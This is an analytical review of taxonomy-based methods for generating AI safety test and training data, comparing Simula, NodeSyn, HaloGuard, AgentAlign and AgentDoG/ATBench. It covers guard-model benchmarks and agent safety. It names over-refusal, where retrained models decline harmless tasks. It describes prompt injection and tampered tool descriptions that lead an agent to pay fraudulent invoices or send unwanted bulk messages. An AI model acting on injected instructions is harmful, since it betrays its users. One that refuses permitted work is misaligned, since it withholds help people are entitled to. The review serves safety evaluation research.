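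Davidson and colleagues compared versions that differed in two ways. First, some drew only on the top level of each taxonomy, while others drew on nodes at every level. Second, in some versions, the model wrote several different scenario prompts for each combination and chose one at random, and half of the chosen prompts were made more complex. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the data. For each version and dataset size, the researchers trained the small model Gemma 3 4B ten times and averaged the results.

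| Version | Levels used | Varied prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Top only | No |
| Local | Top only | Yes |
| Global | All | No |
| Local + Global | All | Yes |

Using the deeper levels without varied prompts gave no improvement over the baseline on LEXam, a set of law exam questions, and accuracy on GSM8K grew slightly more slowly with extra data. With varied prompts but without the deeper levels, accuracy on a multiple-choice test about cyber threats levelled off sooner than in the versions that used all levels. Accuracy was also much lower with 4,000 or 16,000 training items on a task that matches software vulnerabilities to standard weakness categories. Using both deeper levels and varied prompts improved performance on every dataset at every size.

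A small dataset drawn from a few broad nodes may leave out many of the categories the test covers, which would explain the weakness-matching result. The same might happen with a safety test that covers many distinct attacks, though none of the five datasets measures safe behaviour. The cyber-threat tests measure knowledge, and a model that knows about invoice fraud can still pay a fraudulent invoice.

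The comparison is also limited as evidence about depth. It sets one level against more than one, so it doesn't show whether a developer should stop at two or go on to four. The varied prompts added complexity too, and on GSM8K, the most complex 40% of the data gave 10% higher accuracy than the least complex 40% at 64,000 items. The versions had equal numbers of items, but the more elaborate ones needed up to five times as many model calls per item as the baseline.

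Davidson and colleagues offer a useful guide to when to stop dividing and start varying the prompts, based on the ratio of N, the number of items, to V, the number of distinct combinations of nodes. With 100 items and 200 combinations, half the combinations get nothing, and further division only adds more empty ones. With 800 items, each combination gets four. As N/V grows, separate requests for the same combination start to produce similar results. Writing several prompts together helps at first. At very large ratios, Simula can show the model its previous attempts, much as Dynamic Context Evolution does. HARM's 57 questions per descriptor might have benefited from this, while TreeSynth's ten items per leaf probably needed it less.

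Deeper division can lose more categories because a model expanding a taxonomy can miss some at each level, and the ratio doesn't measure this loss. If the model finds 90% of the right children every time, and everything below a missing node is missing too, only about 66% of the leaves remain after four levels. Simula tries to limit the loss by proposing children several times, having the model criticise the combined list, and planning each level so that its nodes are similarly narrow.

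Davidson and colleagues tested this procedure against taxonomies written by experts. On harmful online content, Simula recovered 75% of the experts' categories, compared with 59% when the model expanded the taxonomy without those extra steps. It also added many sensible categories that the experts had not listed. These figures are approximate because a model from the same family judged the matches. Still, Simula missed about a quarter of a published list of harms, which is a good reason to have people check the upper levels before a model divides them further.

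Narrower topics can also require knowledge the generating model lacks. Gemini answered only 57% of the LEXam questions correctly, and when asked to verify the law questions and answers it had generated, it rejected 61% of them. On that dataset, adding more items improved Gemma's accuracy only when the items were the least complex ones. An unusual payment scenario could fail in the same way if the model writing the "safe" trajectory can't determine whether the agent should pay, ask or refuse.

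## NodeSyn: two levels compared with three

HARM's experiments did not establish the value of its lower levels, and Simula's compared one level with several on tests of knowledge. In *NodeSynth*, Rashid, Yang and colleagues at Google (2026) wrote one set of safety test queries from two levels of a taxonomy and another from three, then counted how often chatbots answered each set unsafely. They call their system NodeSyn, or NodeSynth in the current version of the paper. The average failure rate was modestly higher with three levels in both domains they tested, but the two sets also differed in ways other than depth.

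### From a topic to a test query

NodeSyn starts from a concept such as self-harm and a definition of it. Gemini 2.5 Flash proposes broad categories for level 1 and topics within them for level 2, and subject experts correct the result. Another model then adds three keywords to each topic to form level 3. In one prompt's example from hate speech, the topic "germs", under dehumanisation, gets the keywords "vermin", "disease" and "filth". This last step is smaller than HARM's, which divided each bucket into about eight descriptors on average.

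To tie the queries to documented harms, Gemini next searches the web for a research paper on the topic and extracts the occupations, demographic groups and countries most affected. Rashid and colleagues acknowledge that this step can still introduce invented details. The search prompt they list for the experimental data is looser. It requests three groups of people, such as doctors or patients, who are likely to ask about a level-1 category, and it doesn't request a source document. These groups depend only on level 1, so they probably didn't differ much between the two sets.

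Finally, a template combines the category, topic, keywords, affected groups, country and intended use, and a model writes several queries from it. In an example for a video generator, the path goes from heritage to culinary to recipes, and the country is Poland. One query describes a family baking a poppy seed roll for Christmas while the grandmother gives advice. The two-level set used only the category and the topic.

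The template has a single slot for keywords, which could hold one keyword or all three. If it held all three, the third level added detail to each prompt without dividing the topic further. The experiment would then be weaker evidence about depth.

### Reviewers disagreed about the third level

Eleven researchers reviewed the first two levels for accuracy, completeness, specificity and relevance. Three of them checked each item, and the majority decided. Agreement was consistently 90% or higher. At the third level, the reviewers disagreed so much that Rashid and colleagues judged manual annotation impractical to repeat for every new evaluation. The paper doesn't report how far agreement fell, but the drop is consistent with *ATBench*, where annotators had the most trouble with categories of similar meaning.

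The team's solution was to train a model to write the third level. Experts wrote 2,576 complete example paths through a taxonomy, and the team fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on 80% of them. To test the model, they compared its keywords with the experts' using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of items two lists share divided by the number of distinct items across both. Two lists of three keywords with two in common score 2/4, or 0.5. The average score rose from 0.54 before fine-tuning to 0.70 afterwards. Four reviewers also rated taxonomies without knowing which model had written them, and gave the fine-tuned model an average accuracy of 88%, compared with 60% for ordinary Gemini.

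That is a large improvement, but the reviewers rated 531 topics in education and culture. The depth experiment covered medical advice and self-harm, where the keywords may have been better or worse.

Fine-tuning also can't settle the reviewers' disagreements. If experts can't agree on which keywords belong under a topic, a model trained on their lists will reproduce the preferences of whoever wrote them. This does little harm when the keywords are used to generate queries, because several different lists could produce equally useful ones. It matters more when the keywords are used for diagnosis, as Rashid and colleagues also propose. Each query keeps the keywords it came from, so nobody has to label it later. But a failure traced to one keyword is hard to interpret if another expert would have filed the query under a different one.

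### Failure rates by model

Rashid and colleagues sent both sets of queries to four chatbots and had Gemini 3.0 grade the answers.

| Domain | Chatbot | Two levels | Three levels | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | Llama 4 Scout | 23.56% | 26.74% | +3.18 |
| Medical advice | Claude 4.5 Haiku | 26.15% | 32.29% | +6.14 |
| Medical advice | GPT o4-mini | 26.72% | 31.25% | +4.53 |
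| Medical advice | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22.99% | 28.82% | +5.83 |
| Medical advice | Average | 24.86% | 29.78% | +4.92 |
| Self-harm | Llama 4 Scout | 22.60% | 25.49% | +2.89 |
| Self-harm | Claude 4.5 Haiku | 15.38% | 15.88% | +0.50 |
| Self-harm | GPT o4-mini | 7.45% | 9.89% | +2.44 |
| Self-harm | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.62% | 14.62% | +5.00 |
| Self-harm | Average | 13.76% | 16.47% | +2.71 |

The failure rate rose for every chatbot in both domains, though barely for Claude 4.5 Haiku on self-harm. Rashid and colleagues report p-values of 0.0027 for medical advice and 0.0076 for self-harm. Each p-value is the chance of an increase at least this large if the two sets were equally likely to draw unsafe answers.

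The study also included queries that Gemini wrote without a taxonomy, which produced failures only 6.5% of the time on medical advice and 5.1% on self-harm. More than three quarters of the increase from these rates to the three-level rates was already present with two levels. Depth can't explain all of that increase either, because the prompt for the medical queries without a taxonomy called for explicit demands for a diagnosis and attempts to get round a refusal, which a chatbot can easily recognise and answer with a warning.

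### What counted as a failure

For medical advice, an answer failed if it contained no disclaimer. A chatbot that recommended a specific dose passed if it also said it was not a doctor. The increase of almost five points therefore means more answers lacked a disclaimer, and a missing disclaimer is a rather weak measure of danger.

It also makes the result depend on the subject of the queries. Those about "malpractice liability" and "emergency medical protocols" contributed most of the failures. A question about malpractice is barely a request for medical advice, so a direct answer without a disclaimer may be reasonable. If the third-level keywords moved queries towards professional or legal matters, the failure rate would rise without the answers becoming more harmful.

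The self-harm test has a similar problem. An answer could fail either for giving instructions or for discussing self-harm without offering sources of help. Queries about injury severity, written from a researcher's point of view, were among the largest contributors to Claude 4.5 Haiku's failures. A suicidal teenager should certainly get a helpline number, but a researcher asking how to grade injuries may not need one.

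Human reviewers checked 700 of Gemini 3.0's grades and found 60 wrong (8.57%). If Gemini 3.0 made mistakes equally often on the two-level and three-level sets, the true difference is somewhat larger than the measured one. But if it was about three percentage points more likely to fail an acceptable answer to a three-level query, that alone would account for the self-harm result. The published error rate doesn't separate the two sets.

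Three guard models also checked the self-harm answers and flagged far fewer. On the three-level set, Qwen3Guard flagged 4.21% of answers, ShieldGemma 1.44% and Llama Guard 0.56%. Rashid and colleagues see this as a serious weakness in the guard models. They may be partly right, but the grading rubric was also broader than the rule they gave ShieldGemma, which covered content such as suicide instructions and did not require answers to include sources of help. They report no guard results for the two-level set, so the evidence about depth comes from Gemini 3.0 alone.

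### What else came with the third level

Rashid and colleagues conclude that a fine-tuned third level is necessary, but they didn't test a third level without the fine-tuning. The generator that wrote the third level was fine-tuned on expert examples, including 327 on health or medical advice and 127 on self-harm or suicide, so the three-level queries drew on expert knowledge of the domains in the test. A developer who asked an ordinary model for three keywords per topic might get a smaller gain, or none.

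The mix of topics may also have differed, which would matter because failures clustered in a few level-2 topics. If the three-level medical set contained more queries about malpractice, its failure rate would be higher even if the keywords had no effect.

A better experiment would keep the level-2 topics and the number of queries per topic constant, and compare queries with no keywords, with keywords from ordinary Gemini, and with keywords from the fine-tuned model. A fourth set of queries with details unrelated to the harm, such as the time of day or the user's hobby, would also be useful, because almost any added detail might help a little.

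### Four answers to the same query

The p-values are probably too small, because the test pooled the answers of all four chatbots. Rashid and colleagues give percentages without the number of queries, but the percentages fit 348 two-level and 288 three-level queries on medical advice, and 416 and 718 on self-harm. With those counts, treating every answer as independent reproduces both p-values, so that is almost certainly how they ran the test. (The paper's own total of 4,459 graded answers is lower than these counts imply, and may cover only part of the data.)

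Four answers to one query are not independent tests. If the query's wording makes a disclaimer seem out of place, several chatbots will probably leave it out. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, expects scores on the same question to be correlated even across unrelated models.

A formula from survey sampling gives the size of the problem. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, a test of cultural values in language models, cite it in their discussion of repeated measurements:

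design effect = 1 + ρ(n̄ − 1)

Here, n̄ is the average number of answers per query, which is 4, and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same query. The standard error grows by the square root of the design effect. With ρ = 0.4, the design effect is 2.2 and the standard error is about 1.5 times as large as the pooled test assumes. The p-values then change as follows:

| Correlation between chatbots | Medical advice | Self-harm |
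|---|---|---|
| 0 (as published) | 0.0027 | 0.0076 |
| 0.2 | 0.014 | 0.027 |
| 0.4 | 0.031 | 0.051 |
| 0.6 | 0.048 | 0.073 |

The true correlation is unknown. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) scored six small models on the same 1,497 multiple-choice questions, and the reported standard errors imply a correlation of roughly 0.37. Several of those models were variants of each other, which probably raised the correlation, and failures on safety queries may be correlated to a different degree. At 0.37, the p-value would be about 0.03 for medical advice and just under the usual threshold of 0.05 for self-harm.

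The queries may also be related to each other, because NodeSyn writes several from one template, with the same topic and user group. Reading tests similarly have several questions about one passage, and Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error on one test but raised it by only 10% on another. The medical result would lose significance if its standard error grew by a factor of 1.7, and the self-harm result would if its standard error grew by a factor of 1.5.

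The self-harm result also depends heavily on one chatbot. Without Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average rises only from 15.1% to 17.1%, and even the pooled test gives a p-value of about 0.07. Dropping the most favourable chatbot will weaken any result, but here it leaves little evidence that the third level matters for self-harm. The medical increase is more consistent and more likely to be real.

Someone with the grades could easily improve the statistical part by averaging the four verdicts on each query, comparing those averages, and adjusting for queries from the same template.

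### What the extra failures are worth

Suppose a developer wants 1,000 unsafe answers to medical queries, to use as HARM used Zephyr's failures. At the average rates above, this would take about 4,020 answers to two-level queries or 3,360 to three-level ones. The ratio is almost the same for self-harm, so in both domains a developer could skip the third level, generate 20% more queries and expect to find as many failures. Queries for a chatbot are cheap, so this may cost less than hiring experts to write 2,576 examples and fine-tuning a generator. Needing fewer tests would save more money for agents, where each test is a whole trajectory, but NodeSyn's test covered only chatbots.

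The third level could be worth adding if it uncovered kinds of failure that two-level queries miss, however many the developer generates. An average failure rate can't show this because it doesn't measure how much the failures differ from each other. A hundred answers that all omit the same disclaimer may teach a model little more than ten would. Rashid and colleagues built NodeSyn for evaluation and did not train a chatbot on either set of queries, so their results don't show whether training on the three-level queries would make a model safer.

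## HaloGuard: fine categories for generation, coarse ones for labels

NodeSyn's reviewers could not agree on keywords at the third level of a taxonomy. In July 2026, the US company Astroware AI released a guard model whose taxonomy also has three levels and many more leaves, but its design doesn't require anyone to agree on which leaf an example belongs to. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes how a language model is given a leaf before it writes each example, while the guard model learns to assign only broad labels.

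### From 2,940 subcategories to one verdict

Astroware calls its taxonomy a constitution, after an Anthropic method that generates a guard's training data from written rules. Of its 46 top-level policies, 29 cover harms such as violence, fraud and offensive hacking, and 17 cover ordinary subjects such as programming and daily life. The policies divide into 490 categories and then 2,940 subcategories.

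Many of the subcategories do not describe harms. The ordinary subjects account for 524 of them, and each harm policy also includes harmless subcategories. A pilot version of the violence policy has 17 harmful subcategories and 15 harmless ones. If the other harm policies have a similar mix, about 1,300 of the 2,940 subcategories describe harms, fewer than the 2,255 descriptors in HARM.

The finished dataset contains 1,259,451 records, or about 428 per subcategory. However, 779,141 of these are translations from English into 46 other languages. Another 469,859 are marked as English, or about 160 per subcategory, and some of those are encoded or reformatted copies of other prompts.

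The guard learns 75 labels, each combining a verdict of safe or unsafe with a policy. Astroware doesn't list them, but the number fits a safe and an unsafe label for each of the 29 harm policies and one safe label for each of the 17 ordinary subjects (2 × 29 + 17 = 75). If so, the labels make no distinctions below the top level. An application can use the verdict and policy to block some prompts and send others to a human reviewer.

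Reliability is a better reason than computing time for keeping the labels coarse. With 2,940 labels, a labeller could confuse about 4.3 million pairs, compared with 2,775 pairs for 75 labels. *ATBench*'s annotators had trouble with a list of only 14. Computing time is probably not the reason, because *SingGuard-NSFA* could run tens of thousands of small classifiers within its time limit, though it too uses only one per broad domain.

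### From arson to fire investigation

One path through the tree runs from violence to arson to choosing and using accelerants, the flammable substances that make a fire spread. The entry for this last subcategory has a description and two lists. The first list contains words that appear in both harmful and harmless prompts, such as "accelerant" and "pour pattern". The second contains harmless subjects that a guard might mistake for arson: analysing a fire investigation report, detecting accelerants in a laboratory, lighting a campfire and teaching fire science.

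The generating model receives a real prompt as a style guide, then writes a harmful prompt and its harmless counterpart in a single call. In an invented example, the harmful prompt is a question about which accelerant would burn down a rival's shop fastest, and the harmless one is a trainee investigator's question about how a pour pattern reveals that somebody used an accelerant. The two are similar in length and tone and share the suspicious words, so a guard that judges by the word "accelerant" alone will misclassify one of them. HARM's training pairs lacked this contrast, and its retrained chatbot refused harmless questions more often.

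Every harmless counterpart takes one of nine angles, including law, history, journalism and detection. Its specification lists four to six real statutes, cases, agencies or incidents, and forbids operational detail. Astroware checked these references by web search during development and corrected errors in roughly 3% of them.

Astroware also crosses each subcategory with three lists that describe the form of the prompt. For accelerants, the prompt can be a direct request, a role play or a hypothetical question. It can ask for an overview, steps or technical detail, and it can call for prose, a list, or questions and answers. That makes 27 combinations for one subcategory. With the average of 160 English records per subcategory, each combination would get about six.

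The pairs could create a new shortcut. If harmless prompts usually sound as if they come from a lawyer or an investigator, the guard may learn to label any prompt that sounds that way as harmless. Astroware tries to prevent this by adding research and professional pretexts to both harmful and harmless prompts, so that the pretext doesn't reveal the label. The precaution is sensible, but Astroware doesn't test its effect separately.

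### Does a harmless counterpart need a narrow category?

Astroware's most distinctive argument for fine division is that a harmful category must be narrow to have a harmless counterpart. "Violence" has no obvious counterpart, because boxing, military history and a plan to "kill it in the market" are all harmless in different ways. Harmless counterparts are much easier to name for a narrow category such as choosing an accelerant.

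However, the prompts in a training pair have to be specific, but they can come from a broad category. Once a model has written a request about burning down a shop, it can write a harmless version whether the original instruction said "accelerants" or only "violence". *HaloGuard 1.0* builds on work by Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, who revised individual documents to change the correct label while keeping most of the text. Their method works on one text at a time and needs no taxonomy of harms.

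A weaker version of the argument, that narrow categories give the developer a checklist for the harmless data, is more convincing. Astroware can list likely confusions before generating anything, and its software reports an error if any harmful subcategory lacks a harmless counterpart. A model given only the category "violence" might write hundreds of harmless prompts about boxing and video games, and nobody would notice that none involved fire investigators.

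Splitting a category improves the checklist only if the new categories have different harmless counterparts. Suppose a developer splits accelerants into liquids and solids. Fire investigators deal with both, so the two categories would have nearly the same counterparts, and the split would add little protection against over-refusal. A split between arson and assault is more useful because it adds emergency doctors and self-defence teachers to the checklist.

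### Three risks of a fine taxonomy

Astroware acknowledges that finer taxonomies can result in too few examples in some cells, inconsistent boundaries and wrong labels. It briefly describes a remedy for each.

To keep any subcategory from having too few examples, Astroware sets a target count for each one and upsamples those that fall short. Targets work well for generated data because a developer can generate more examples of a rare harm instead of waiting for users to supply them. Upsampling helps less if it means repeating existing examples, as it usually does. Neither method ensures that the extra prompts contain new ideas.

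The data is also sparse in places. Translations average only about six per subcategory in each language, and Astroware caps them at eight. The final test set has 10,451 records, or fewer than four per subcategory. That is far too few to show where a guard fails, although Astroware argues that results for individual subcategories can do this.

Its results by language look like evidence about thin coverage. The smaller guard wrongly flagged 68.5% of harmless prompts in Indic languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones, compared with 16% to 23% in the other groups. Astroware attributes this to those two groups having the smallest shares of harmful training examples, but its own figures contradict the claim. Harmful prompts make up 28.7% of the Indic data and 30.1% of the Southeast Asian data, but only 25.4% of the data in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, where the guard wrongly flagged 22.5%. The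 average Indic language also has about as many records as the average European one. Poor translations or the base model's weaker grasp of the languages could equally be responsible. (The published averages match a 17-language test in which Hindi is the only Indic language and Thai the only Southeast Asian one, so the problem may not extend to every language in either group.)

To address inconsistent boundaries, Astroware relies on the lists of harmless confusions and on four risk tiers, which determine how much harmless discussion a policy allows. The policy on illegal drugs, for example, allows more than the one on chemical weapons. The lists and tiers help separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, but they don't help separate one harm from another. A request for a phishing email could belong under offensive hacking or fraud, and a list of harmless uses doesn't determine which.

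Coarse labels make most of these overlaps unimportant. Two overlapping arson subcategories still lead to the same violence label. An overlap between policies also leaves the verdict unchanged, but it can cause problems because each of the 75 labels has its own threshold for flagging a prompt. A phishing request that splits the guard's confidence between hacking and fraud could fall below both thresholds.

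The remedy for wrong labels is a binary verdict and a language model that checks each record. The binary verdict probably helps more. An accelerant prompt filed under the wrong kind of arson is still unsafe, so the mistake doesn't affect what the guard learns about safety. Astroware somewhat overstates this protection, since the guard trains on 75 labels and can still learn the wrong policy.

A wrong verdict does more damage. If a prompt about fire investigation is labeled harmless but drifts into a request for instructions, the guard learns to let such requests through. The checking model compares each record with its policy and rewrites prompts that have drifted. It skips batches containing encoded prompts because it can't read them. Astroware doesn't publish the checking model's error rate.

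Astroware also used a model to reject translations that had softened or lost the harmful intent of the original. In a trial on Amharic, this check rejected 29 of 30 harmful prompts that manual review and a separate automatic check found to be accurately translated, and Astroware switched it off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba. Models judge English much more reliably, so the main check may work well, but a developer should compare a model's judgments with those of human reviewers before relying on them to limit wrong labels.

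### Results on seven benchmarks

Astroware tested two sizes of guard, with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters, on seven public sets of prompts. Its main measure is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged prompts that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful prompts that the guard flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that the guard flags, and the false-negative rate is the share of harmful prompts that it misses. Astroware gives two conflicting sets of figures for the larger model.

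| Guard | Average F1 | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 90.9 | 4.3% | 9.5% |
| 4B, abstract and label review | 92.0 or 92.1 | 3.5% | 9.6% |
| 4B, comparison of model sizes | 92.1 | 4.7% | 7.7% |

The conflict affects the choice between the two models. In the first set of figures, the larger model flags fewer harmless prompts and misses about as many harmful ones. In the second, it misses fewer harmful prompts but flags slightly more harmless ones. The model card for Astroware's *HaloGuard 1.0-4B* advertises "materially better recall", which fits only the second set.

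By either set, both guards have a higher average F1 than the eight other open guards that Astroware tested. The best of those, PolyGuard-Qwen, has 7 billion parameters and averaged 87.0. All of these results come from Astroware, and its guards had some advantage from their training data. The 4B model's largest leads over its best rival were 8.9 points on ToxicChat and 7.3 on WildGuardTest. Astroware had used training prompts from both sources as style guides and difficult examples, so the guard had seen similar text, though not the test prompts. The 6.4-point lead on OpenAI's moderation set is better evidence because that set is not among the listed sources. On Aegis, the 4B model trailed its best rival by 3.4 points, even though Astroware had used Aegis training prompts too.

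Astroware also reviewed 1,420 of its guard's apparent errors and concluded that the benchmark label was wrong in 51.5% of them. Among prompts labeled harmful that the guard had passed as safe, 77% of the labels were judged wrong. One of these prompts was "Tell me a joke about men". Correcting the labels reduces the 0.8B model's false-negative rate from 9.5% to 3.1%. Some correction is clearly reasonable, but the reviewers applied Astroware's own policies and looked only at cases where the guard and the benchmark disagreed, so they would not have found harmful prompts that both had labeled safe.

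The low false-positive rate may not extend to other prompts. In the language comparison, the 0.8B model flagged 22.1% of harmless English prompts, about five times its rate on the seven benchmarks. XSTest, which showed the increase in HARM's refusals, would not be a fair test here because Astroware drew thousands of training records from it.

The guard classifies only the prompt, before an agent has done anything. In the invoice scenario, the office manager's request is harmless, so a perfect prompt guard would let it through. The fraud is in an email the assistant opens later. Astroware states that its benchmark scores are not evidence that an agent will act safely.

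### No coarser version to compare

Astroware did not train a guard on data from a coarser version of its taxonomy. The rival guards use broader categories, but they also differ from HaloGuard in base model, amount of data and use of harmless counterparts. Any of these differences could explain HaloGuard's lead.

Results from an earlier Astroware guard suggest that the gain from this type of data can be small. Astroware made *Halo4B-guard-alpha* by fine-tuning an existing guard, Qwen3Guard-4B, on data it had generated, and average F1 rose from 0.858 to 0.865. Qwen3Guard-4B was already good, and the data may have differed from HaloGuard's, so this result can't settle the question either.

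A useful experiment would be to train four guards on equal numbers of records, two with data generated from the 46 policies and two with data generated from the 2,940 subcategories. In each pair, one guard's data would include harmless counterparts and the other's would include unrelated harmless prompts. If harmless counterparts reduce false positives only when the categories are narrow, Astroware's argument is right. If they help just as much with 46 policies, a developer could get most of the benefit without writing thousands of subcategories.

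### SafeAtlas-VL: 55 categories to find images, 15 to label them

The same separation can work for data that a developer collects. In *SafeAtlas-VL*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) started with about 238 million images from the web and image generators, and needed to find those relevant to safety. Their taxonomy has 15 harm categories divided into 55 subcategories. For each subcategory, language models wrote ten keyword phrases and more than 150 descriptions of scenes. CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text, then found the closest phrase or description for each image. The researchers discarded images that matched nothing well enough.

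Other models wrote requests and answers about the remaining images, using the subcategory as context. But the resulting guard learns to predict only the 15 broad categories, and Wang and colleagues warn against treating the 55 subcategories as another set of labels to predict. Even with 15, the largest version of the guard chose the right category for only 76.7% of the test examples that had one, compared with 73.3% for GPT-5.4.

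Developers have less control over the size of each cell when they find images than when they generate prompts. The dataset has 33,041 requests about copyright infringement but only 297 in the subcategory for false or misleading claims about illegal drugs. Overlap between subcategories may explain part of that gap. "Drug trafficking" is a search phrase for both this subcategory and drug-related crimes, which has 3,565 requests. Each image can go to only one subcategory, so if most of the matches go to one, few are left for the other.

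This overlap also limits what coarse labels can fix. Drug-related crimes belong under illegal activities, while the smaller subcategory belongs under the erosion of trust in public information. An image of drug dealing put in the wrong subcategory therefore gets the wrong broad category too. A developer can tolerate overlapping subcategories within one broad category, but should check for near-duplicates across broad categories before using those categories as labels.

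Wang and colleagues did not compare searching with 55 subcategories against searching with 15, but they did test finer labels for the severity of a risk. Guards trained on five levels from safe to unsafe averaged an F1 of about 78 across 11 tests, while those trained on only the two extremes averaged about 68. The two-level version discarded the disputed middle levels, so the loss of difficult examples may account for some of the difference. Severity levels also have an order that harm categories lack, so a guard can be nearly right when it chooses a neighbouring level but not when it mistakes fraud for defamation.

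## AgentAlign, AgentDoG and ATBench: categories for agents that use tools

HaloGuard's taxonomy only has to describe what a prompt asks for, but a taxonomy for agents also needs to describe where the danger came from and what the agent did. *AgentAlign* uses one fairly coarse tree and gets its variety from tools. AgentDoG, a guard model for trajectories, and *ATBench*, which tests such models, share a taxonomy of three short lists.

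### AgentAlign: 64 kinds of misuse

Three of AgentAlign's four researchers had also worked on HARM, and AgentAlign starts from HARM's taxonomy. It keeps the harms that involve taking an action and arranges them in two levels, with eight categories that each have seven to nine subcategories. Online fraud, for example, includes phishing, money laundering and wire fraud. This gives 64 leaf categories, compared with 2,255 in HARM.

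Much of the variety comes from behaviour chains, sequences of actions that could serve a harmful purpose. Zhang and colleagues listed 42 things an agent can do with tools, such as searching the web, editing files or making a payment. A language model then proposed chains of one to five actions for each subcategory. One chain for plagiarism is to search the web, edit files and publish a post. After manual review, 240 chains remained, just under four per subcategory.

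Each action can use any of several tools. For example, a web search can go through Google, Bing, Brave or Baidu. A chain with N steps and M tools per step has M^N versions, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a rich space of combinations. But their environment has only 86 tools for 42 actions, or about two each, so a typical three-step chain has about eight versions. Replacing Google with Bing also doesn't change whether an agent should refuse. Using different chains probably adds more useful variety, because it changes what the agent would have to do.

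A model wrote harmful requests from each chain and its subcategory, and harmless requests from the same chains with no mention of the harm. The final dataset has 14,739 of these harmful and harmless requests, about 230 per subcategory, plus 4,010 ordinary tool-use examples from two open datasets. Claude-3.5-Haiku wrote refusals for the harmful requests, and Mistral-Large carried out the harmless ones in the simulated environment.

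Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three small open models and tested them on AgentHarm, which has 176 harmful tasks and 176 harmless ones. The task score measures how well an agent completes the tasks, so a safer agent scores lower on the harmful ones.

| Model | Harmful tasks refused | Harmful task score | Harmless tasks refused | Harmless task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 0.0% → 79.5% | 67.4% → 10.5% | 0.0% → 2.8% | 69.1% → 63.3% |
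| Qwen-2.5-7B | 21.6% → 85.8% | 41.9% → 6.7% | 0.0% → 5.7% | 53.4% → 64.2% |
| Functionary-Small | 52.8% → 88.6% | 21.7% → 5.5% | 0.6% → 12.5% | 45.9% → 53.5% |

All three models became much safer, but the side effects varied. Functionary refused 22 harmless tasks after training, up from one. Even so, both Functionary and Qwen got better at harmless tasks, probably because they learned to use tools from Mistral-Large's trajectories. An ablation on Qwen supports this explanation. When Zhang and colleagues removed the harmless requests from its training data, its harmless task score fell to around 35%, well below its score before training. When they removed the harmful requests instead, its harmful task score was almost the same as before training.

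These ablations changed the mix of data but not the taxonomy, so they can't show whether 8 categories would have worked as well as 64. One result suggests that an agent can learn to refuse harms that have no category of their own. Refusal rates for harms such as harassment and hate speech rose by as much as 60 to 70 percentage points, though AgentAlign has no separate category for either. The closest leaf categories are cyberstalking, doxing and several kinds of discrimination. The models may have learned something general about malicious requests that they could also have learned from a coarser taxonomy.

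AgentAlign's tree has no place for the invoice scenario because its categories cover only users with bad intentions. The wire-fraud leaf covers a user who wants to defraud somebody, whereas the office manager is the victim. Dividing wire fraud further wouldn't help, since every new leaf would still describe a malicious user.

### Three short lists in place of one tree

*AgentDoG* (Liu, Ren et al., 2026) criticises taxonomies that list prompt injection and unauthorised access as parallel categories. Prompt injection, in which somebody plants instructions in text that the agent reads, is a source of risk, while unauthorised access is one of its possible results. The same trajectory can easily contain both, so a labeller who must choose between them has no right answer.

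The solution in *AgentDoG* is to ask three questions about each trajectory, each with its own list of answers:

| Question | List | Categories | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the risk come from? | Risk source | 8 | Malicious user instruction, indirect prompt injection, corrupted tool feedback |
| How did the agent fail? | Failure mode | 14 | Unconfirmed or over-privileged action, failure to validate tool outputs |
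| What harm followed? | Real-world harm | 10 | Financial, privacy, physical |

Combining the three lists gives 8 × 14 × 10 = 1,120 cells from only 32 category definitions. Labelling is also simpler, because a labeller could confuse only 164 pairs of categories within the three lists, compared with 626,640 pairs in a single list of 1,120.

A tree would also have to put one of the questions at the top. If risk source came first and failure mode second, a developer who wanted all the trajectories that ended in financial loss would have to collect them from 112 branches. With separate lists, the developer can search by harm.

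Liu and colleagues call the three lists orthogonal, which overstates how independent they are. One failure mode is choosing a malicious tool, which an agent can do only if a malicious tool is available. Another, failing to validate tool outputs, is a natural match for corrupted tool feedback. It can also be unclear which list a category belongs in. One passage in *AgentDoG* treats unauthorised access as a harm, while another treats it as agent behaviour.

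### 1,120 cells and 497 unsafe trajectories

*ATBench* has 497 unsafe trajectories, so at least 623 of the 1,120 cells must be empty. If each trajectory had been assigned to a cell uniformly at random, about 402 cells would be filled (by the formula for distinct ideas). Li and colleagues don't report how many cells are filled, or how many of the 1,120 describe something that could plausibly happen.

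Some of the combinations are probably awkward, because AgentDoG's data pipeline draws a category from each list independently, and a planner model then has to come up with a scenario that fits all three. In one example from *ATBench*, a tampered tool description contains the claim that an account's followers have implicitly agreed to receive bulk messages. The agent sends a promotion to 15 of them on Instagram, and the label for the resulting harm is psychological and emotional. Annoyance at an unwanted promotion is a very mild psychological harm, so the label may reflect the category the planner was given more than the events in the scenario.

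AgentDoG's quality filter kept about 52% of the trajectories generated for training. Implausible combinations of labels may explain some rejections, since the filter checks whether each trajectory matches its labels. But the filter also removes malformed tool calls and incomplete conversations, so the rejection rate can't be used to estimate how many combinations are implausible.

A benchmark can't measure a guard model's accuracy on empty cells. Even the 112 combinations of risk source and failure mode average only 4.4 unsafe trajectories each. Categories within a single list have more, averaging 62 trajectories per risk source, 50 per harm and 36 per failure mode, although some may be much smaller. When the failure was choosing a malicious tool, three models identified it correctly 5.6%, 16.7% and 22.2% of the time. Those percentages fit one, three and four correct answers out of 18 trajectories,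 or twice as many out of 36. With so few trajectories, one or two answers can noticeably change a model's score.

Sparse cells matter less for training, because trajectories in different cells can share a risk source, failure mode or harm. An example in which a false tool result costs somebody money may also help a guard model recognise one that leads to a privacy breach. AgentDoG's training set has more than 100,000 trajectories, or about 90 per cell if divided evenly, but a guard model can learn from far fewer.

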